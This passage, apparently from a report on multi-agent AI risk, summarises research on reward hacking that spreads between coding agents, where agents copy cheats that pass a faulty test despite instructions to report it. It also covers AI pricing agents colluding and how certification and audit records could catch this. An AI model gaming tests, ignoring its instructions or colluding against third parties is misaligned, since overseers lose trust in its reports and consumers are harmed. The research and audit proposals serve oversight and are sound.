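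- Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate by agents that share a goal, such as two vans from one fleet that each wait for the other to go.
- Conflict is a failure to cooperate by agents whose goals differ, such as traders who hold out for one more cent until the market closes.
- Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else, such as rival sellers who keep prices high.

Bad behaviour can also spread between agents that have no rivalry and no need to cooperate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions required agents to report the problem and forbade code that merely produced the expected answer. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running the model gpt-5.6-luna.

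When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that could see each other's earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so these figures measure how readily cheating spreads, not how often it starts.

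Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether hiding rejected work helps.

Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20% cheated if the earlier cheat was unlabeled, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted that cheat.

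The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't settle which company's models are safer, since an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in work by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites.

Copied cheating differs from collusion in who gains and what sustains it. The agents in Vaid's teams worked on the same side, and one agent's cheat passed the test whether or not the others cheated. A colluding seller depends on its rivals to keep their prices high, and each rival has an incentive to undercut. Adding a best-responding firm exploits that incentive, but it would not stop copied cheating, because no agent gains by abandoning the cheat.

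Rivals could still learn tricks from each other in the same way. If a public log showed that a junction had accepted a false emergency flag, other owners' agents might send one too. Vaid didn't test agents with competing principals. Such agents might instead report the trick to stop a rival from using it.

### Certifying agents before they trade

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that regulators should assume reasoning agents will collude and should require them to pass a test before they make market decisions. The paper reports that stopping agents based on DeepSeek-R1 from colluding took considerable effort. By contrast, a single instruction was enough to change GPT-5-mini's behavior, so a certifier couldn't assume that a fix for one model would work on another.

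These experiments show what a certification test could miss, although none of them tested certification itself. Gemini 3 Flash would have passed a test that showed it summaries of its own sales and failed one that showed it its rival's price history, so a certificate would have to cover the whole set-up and not just the model. Bichler and colleagues recommend varying what the agent sees, how much it remembers, how often it acts and whom it faces. Testing agents one at a time would also have missed most of the cheating that Vaid found.

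An owner could change the agent's instructions after the test, so a certifier would also need records of what the agent did later. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks an agent's own explanation as the weakest kind of evidence, below records that the agent can't alter. For a pricing agent, these records would include its instructions, the model version and the prices it saw before each decision. An auditor could then replay a round with a lower rival price and check whether the agent still refused to undercut. Since a language model may answer differently each time, the auditor would have to run the replay many times.
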